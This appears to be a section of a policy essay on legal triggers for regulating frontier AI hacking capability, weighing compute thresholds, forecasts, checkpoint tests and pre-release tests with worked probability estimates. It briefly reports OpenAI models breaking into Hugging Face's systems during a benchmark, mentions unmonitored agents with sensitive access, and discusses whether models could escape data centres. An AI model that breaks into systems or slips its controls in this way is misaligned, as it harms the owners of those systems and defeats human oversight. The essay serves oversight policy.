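A trigger can burden a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The following example is an illustration, with invented costs. Suppose that a law treats a model as dangerous if its 50% time horizon for hacking exceeds 20 hours, the estimated length of UK AISI's simulated corporate attack. Suppose also that forecasts are typically off by a factor of two, so that their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one doubling. The chance that the finished model will exceed the danger level is then

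P = 1 − Φ(log₂(D/F))

where D is the danger level, F is the forecast, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A model forecast at 10 hours, half the danger level, has a 16% chance of exceeding it. A model forecast at 5 hours, a quarter of the danger level, has a chance of about 2%.

Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and A the cost of a false alarm. The trigger should fire when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × A, which means when

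P > A / (A + M)

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger should fire when a model has a 10% chance of reaching the danger level. That corresponds to a forecast of 8.2 hours, about 41% of the danger level. Nine in ten of the models that only just set off the trigger will turn out to be harmless, and lawmakers should accept this if they have weighed the two errors correctly.

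The ratio of nine could mean that a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $90 million. A miss would cost $90 million on average if 9% of missed models led to an attack causing $1 billion in damage, one of the harm levels in the draft bill described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The table keeps the cost of a miss at $90 million and varies the duty.

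| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Chance at which the trigger should fire | Forecast horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator | $100,000 | 0.1% | 2.4 hours |
| Outside tests and a short delay | $10 million | 10% | 8.2 hours |
| Blocked training run | $810 million | 90% | 49 hours |

These results depend on the assumed error. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of three rather than two, a model forecast at a quarter of the danger level has a 10% chance of exceeding it instead of 2%, and the trigger for outside tests should fire at 4.9 hours. A factor of two may well be optimistic for a forecast made a year ahead, since Mythos Preview was above the trend by a factor of about 2.8.

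The safety margin brings models under the law earlier. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a developer on the trend reaches 8.2 hours about six months before it reaches 20 hours. If that developer released a model every two months, the law would cover about three more of its models. If the typical error were a factor of three, the margin would grow to nine and a half months.

No margin helps if the law doesn't specify the test conditions, such as the token budget. The planned model in the earlier example had a forecast horizon of 2 hours with a small token budget and 14 hours with a large one. Its chance of exceeding 20 hours is under 0.1% with the small budget and 30% with the large one.

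### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds let regulators avoid forecasting capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Developers already estimate the compute of a large run to budget for it, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Cutting compute usually makes a model worse, so developers have little reason to do it just to avoid a rule. They may be able to lower a particular benchmark score with much less loss of overall performance.

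Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. A high threshold therefore exempts most small companies and universities.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If all three correlations were 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute would correlate with risk at only about 0.5 and would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk between models. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to trigger mainly notification, tests and risk assessments. Regulators could add a few precautions but should lift them if the tests show that they are unnecessary. The EU selects large online platforms for risk assessment in a similar way, by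 counting their monthly users.

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024, questioning whether compute is a useful proxy for risk and warning that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooks the limited role of thresholds as a first filter. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

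Their reply works for false alarms, because later tests can clear a harmless model. It is much weaker for misses, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never get those tests. One of their reasons for counting only pretraining compute is also outdated. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but Reflection used more chip-weeks for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining.

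### Claude models below the threshold

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes post-training. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold could miss capable models.

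The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Mythos and Fable may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, so the statement does not show that the threshold would have missed Anthropic's best hacking models. California's SB 53 covers a developer once any of its models passes the threshold, so one large run could bring Anthropic under the law. But a company that kept every run just below the threshold would not be covered, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier this way.

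Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up well for this number, which had been in California's law for only eleven months. Heim and Koessler's general approach is less affected, because they expected regulators to revise the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects this to affect it more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

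David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would raise costs for smaller developers and is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure weakens his point about leading models, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold. His objection about costs is stronger. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would reduce the cost of a 10^25 run to about $3 million by late 2026. Lawmakers could exempt companies with little revenue, but they would then miss a small company that released a dangerous open-weight model.

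A threshold could instead apply to a company's total computing resources. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 140 times Heim and Koessler's figure for the cost of a single 10^26 FLOP training run, although much of the money may have gone to serving customers. A company-wide threshold would easily have identified Anthropic as a developer to watch, but it would not have shown which of its models to test.

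### How a fixed threshold loosens

If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a capability that needs compute C today will need only C/g^t after t years. With a threefold gain each year, a developer could match a model trained today on 10^26 FLOP with 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years, so lowering the threshold tenfold would give regulators about 2.1 more years. With a tenfold gain each year, it would give them only one.

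Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training roughly three times as compute-efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is also a guess, a developer using those methods could match it with about 10^26 FLOP.

To lower the threshold on a schedule, regulators would need to know how fast efficiency is improving. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a design that saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Small public experiments could therefore understate the gain, and only large developers have the data to correct the estimate.

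Heim and Koessler also mention reasons to raise a threshold over time: evidence that the models it covers are harmless, better protection against attacks, and cheaper chips that bring more small developers under the rule.

A lower threshold is also harder to monitor. With the chips from the earlier compute example, a 60-day training run needs about 48,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 4,800 to reach 10^25. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that rely on watching large computing clusters. Nesov replies that whether it does depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

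A threshold based on loss also allows more capability over time, because post-training improves. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at the same loss, open-weight reasoning models have gained capability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could also distort loss by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

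### Acting earlier or measuring better

A trigger based on hacking ability itself avoids this loosening. The earliest version puts a safety margin on a forecast, as in the calculation above, but gives the developer a reason to forecast low. A developer that expected a horizon of 10 hours could escape the 8.2-hour trigger by reporting 8. Regulators could discourage this by comparing past forecasts with results. If a developer's models had exceeded their forecasts by an average factor of 1.5, the regulator could multiply the next forecast by 1.5.

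Testing checkpoints during training replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. If the remaining error halfway through training were a factor of 1.3, the trigger could wait until the forecast for the finished model reached about 14 hours. Testers would have to give an early checkpoint some post-training before it could work as an agent. They would also have to keep testing during reinforcement learning, because Moonshot's later training greatly improved Kimi K3's exploit score. A developer could still get around the tests by leaving security tasks out of training until after the last test.

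A trigger based on the developer's previous model can take effect before training without relying on the developer's forecast. Suppose a developer's time horizon usually doubles from one model to the next, give or take a factor of two. With the same costs as before, the duties should start once the previous model reaches about 4 hours, or 21% of the danger level.

This works less well when models in the same family differ widely. As *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses, Mythos Preview jumped ahead of Anthropic's trend, while Opus 4.7 returned to it. A trigger based on Mythos Preview would have covered the weaker Opus 4.7 unnecessarily. A trigger that required a complete attack on UK AISI's corporate network would have missed Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 had never completed one. But Opus 4.6 had averaged half of the attack's 32 steps, so a trigger based on steps completed could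 have fired in time.

The law would also have to specify which model counts as the previous one, or a developer could name a weak model and keep its best one private. For a company with no earlier models, regulators could use the best open-weight model instead, since anyone can build on it.

Tests of the finished model are the most accurate, but they also have limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. A cyber test with the same ceiling could not show whether a model had passed a danger level of 20 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

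| Trigger | When it can act | Accuracy for hacking ability | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before training | Low | Keep each run just below the threshold |
| Forecast with a safety margin | Before training | Typically off by a factor of two or more | Forecast low or assume weak tools |
| Previous model | Before training | Good while progress is steady, poor when it jumps | Name a weak model as the previous one |
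| Checkpoint tests | During training | Improves as training proceeds | Save security tasks until after the last test |
| Tests before internal use | After training | High, within the range of the test | Test with weak tools or too few tokens |
| Tests before release | After any internal use | High, within the range of the test | Use weak tools, or keep the model internal |

A law can combine several triggers and match each to a duty, so that the most expensive decisions rest on the best evidence. Developers could have to give notice and improve security before training if the planned training run passes a compute threshold or their previous model was strong. If a checkpoint shows worrying results during training, they could have to pause for fuller tests. The finished model could need approval before staff use it widely.

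### Why release may be too late

A rule that applies only at release lets a company use a dangerous model internally. 机器之心 reports that the strongest model Anthropic uses internally scored 6.9 points higher on the company's capability index than its best released model.

Internal agents can cause damage without an outside attacker. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a benchmark test, so even testing requires a secure environment. Anthropic's August risk report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

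Someone could also steal the model before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, describes how security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messaging system through flaws in other companies' software. This is only indirect evidence, because access to messages is not access to a model's weights. But if the chance of theft were 1% a month and a company kept a finished model for three months before release, there would be about a 3% chance that someone stole it before a release rule applied, and no regulator could then recall it.

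The cost of running a large model limits who could use a stolen copy. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that Anthropic's best models could not escape and run elsewhere because they need specialised machines found essentially only in data centres. The same obstacle would stop many criminals from running a stolen copy, but not a government with its own data centre.

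One of the best reasons to act before training is that good security takes time to build. Heim and Koessler note that a developer who knows the planned compute can secure a large run in advance. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would voluntarily delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and protecting the weights.

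### Would better defence make forecasts unnecessary?

Some security professionals quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established defences deserve more attention than predictions of disaster. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne says businesses and the maintainers of open-source software should harden their systems. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends monitoring AI agents, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour.

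Hardening has a large advantage over forecasting because it also protects against stolen models and models from countries that ignore the law. Suppose better defences doubled the danger level in the earlier example from 20 hours to 40. The chance that a model forecast at 10 hours would exceed the danger level would fall from 16% to 2%. Cutting the typical forecasting error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.4 would also lower the chance to 2%, but it wouldn't make anyone's computers safer.

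Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. A forecast with legal consequences should include at least those details, as well as the type of attack, the target and the test.

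The best answer to the case for defence is that defence takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He also expects AI to help defenders, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes AI systems as likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI. But if a hospital needs nine months to replace vulnerable equipment and horizons double every 4.7 months, the best models' horizon will grow almost fourfold before the hospital finishes.

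Defenders can often get their warning from tests of finished models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so tests of a new closed model show roughly what many more attackers will soon have. A pre-training forecast is most useful for the first model to reach a new level of capability, because its developer needs to have security in place before there is a model to test.

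### What developers would have to disclose

A regulator can check a forecast only if the developer records it before training. The developer could file a dated probability distribution with the regulator or an outside evaluator, along with the test conditions it assumes. The regulator would also need the planned compute for each training stage, the amount of security material in the data, the results of all small trial runs, and the scores of earlier models.

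After training, the developer would report the actual compute, any changes to the plan and the test results. It would have to do this for abandoned and internal models too, since otherwise it could publish only its successful forecasts.

Compute should be the easiest part to verify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each computing task and the chip-hours it used. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That error matters little compared with a capability forecast that is off by a factor of two.

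Information about the research process would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. If AI's share of the research rises, capabilities might grow faster than the old trend predicts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that this share and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

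Disclosure puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. In a passage thezvi quotes, Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and McCandlish says much the same about Anthropic's compute. Both companies published anyway, but detailed training plans would reveal much more.

Outside evaluators could check the sensitive parts of a forecast in confidence and publish its accuracy without revealing the training recipe. METR had similar access for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It saw a draft of an internal Anthropic review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR tried to mark where its own conclusions did too.

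Even with full disclosure, regulators would learn slowly how far to trust the forecasts. If five developers each submitted two a year, regulators would have ten to score after the first year. If the forecast errors were independent, well-calibrated 80% intervals would contain at least eight of the ten results about 68% of the time. Intervals so narrow that each had only a 50% chance of containing its result would do so about 5% of the time. This would be a useful test, but the errors may not be independent, since a general speed-up in AI research could make all ten forecasts too low at once. Regulators would probably need several years of results to set the safety margin with confidence.
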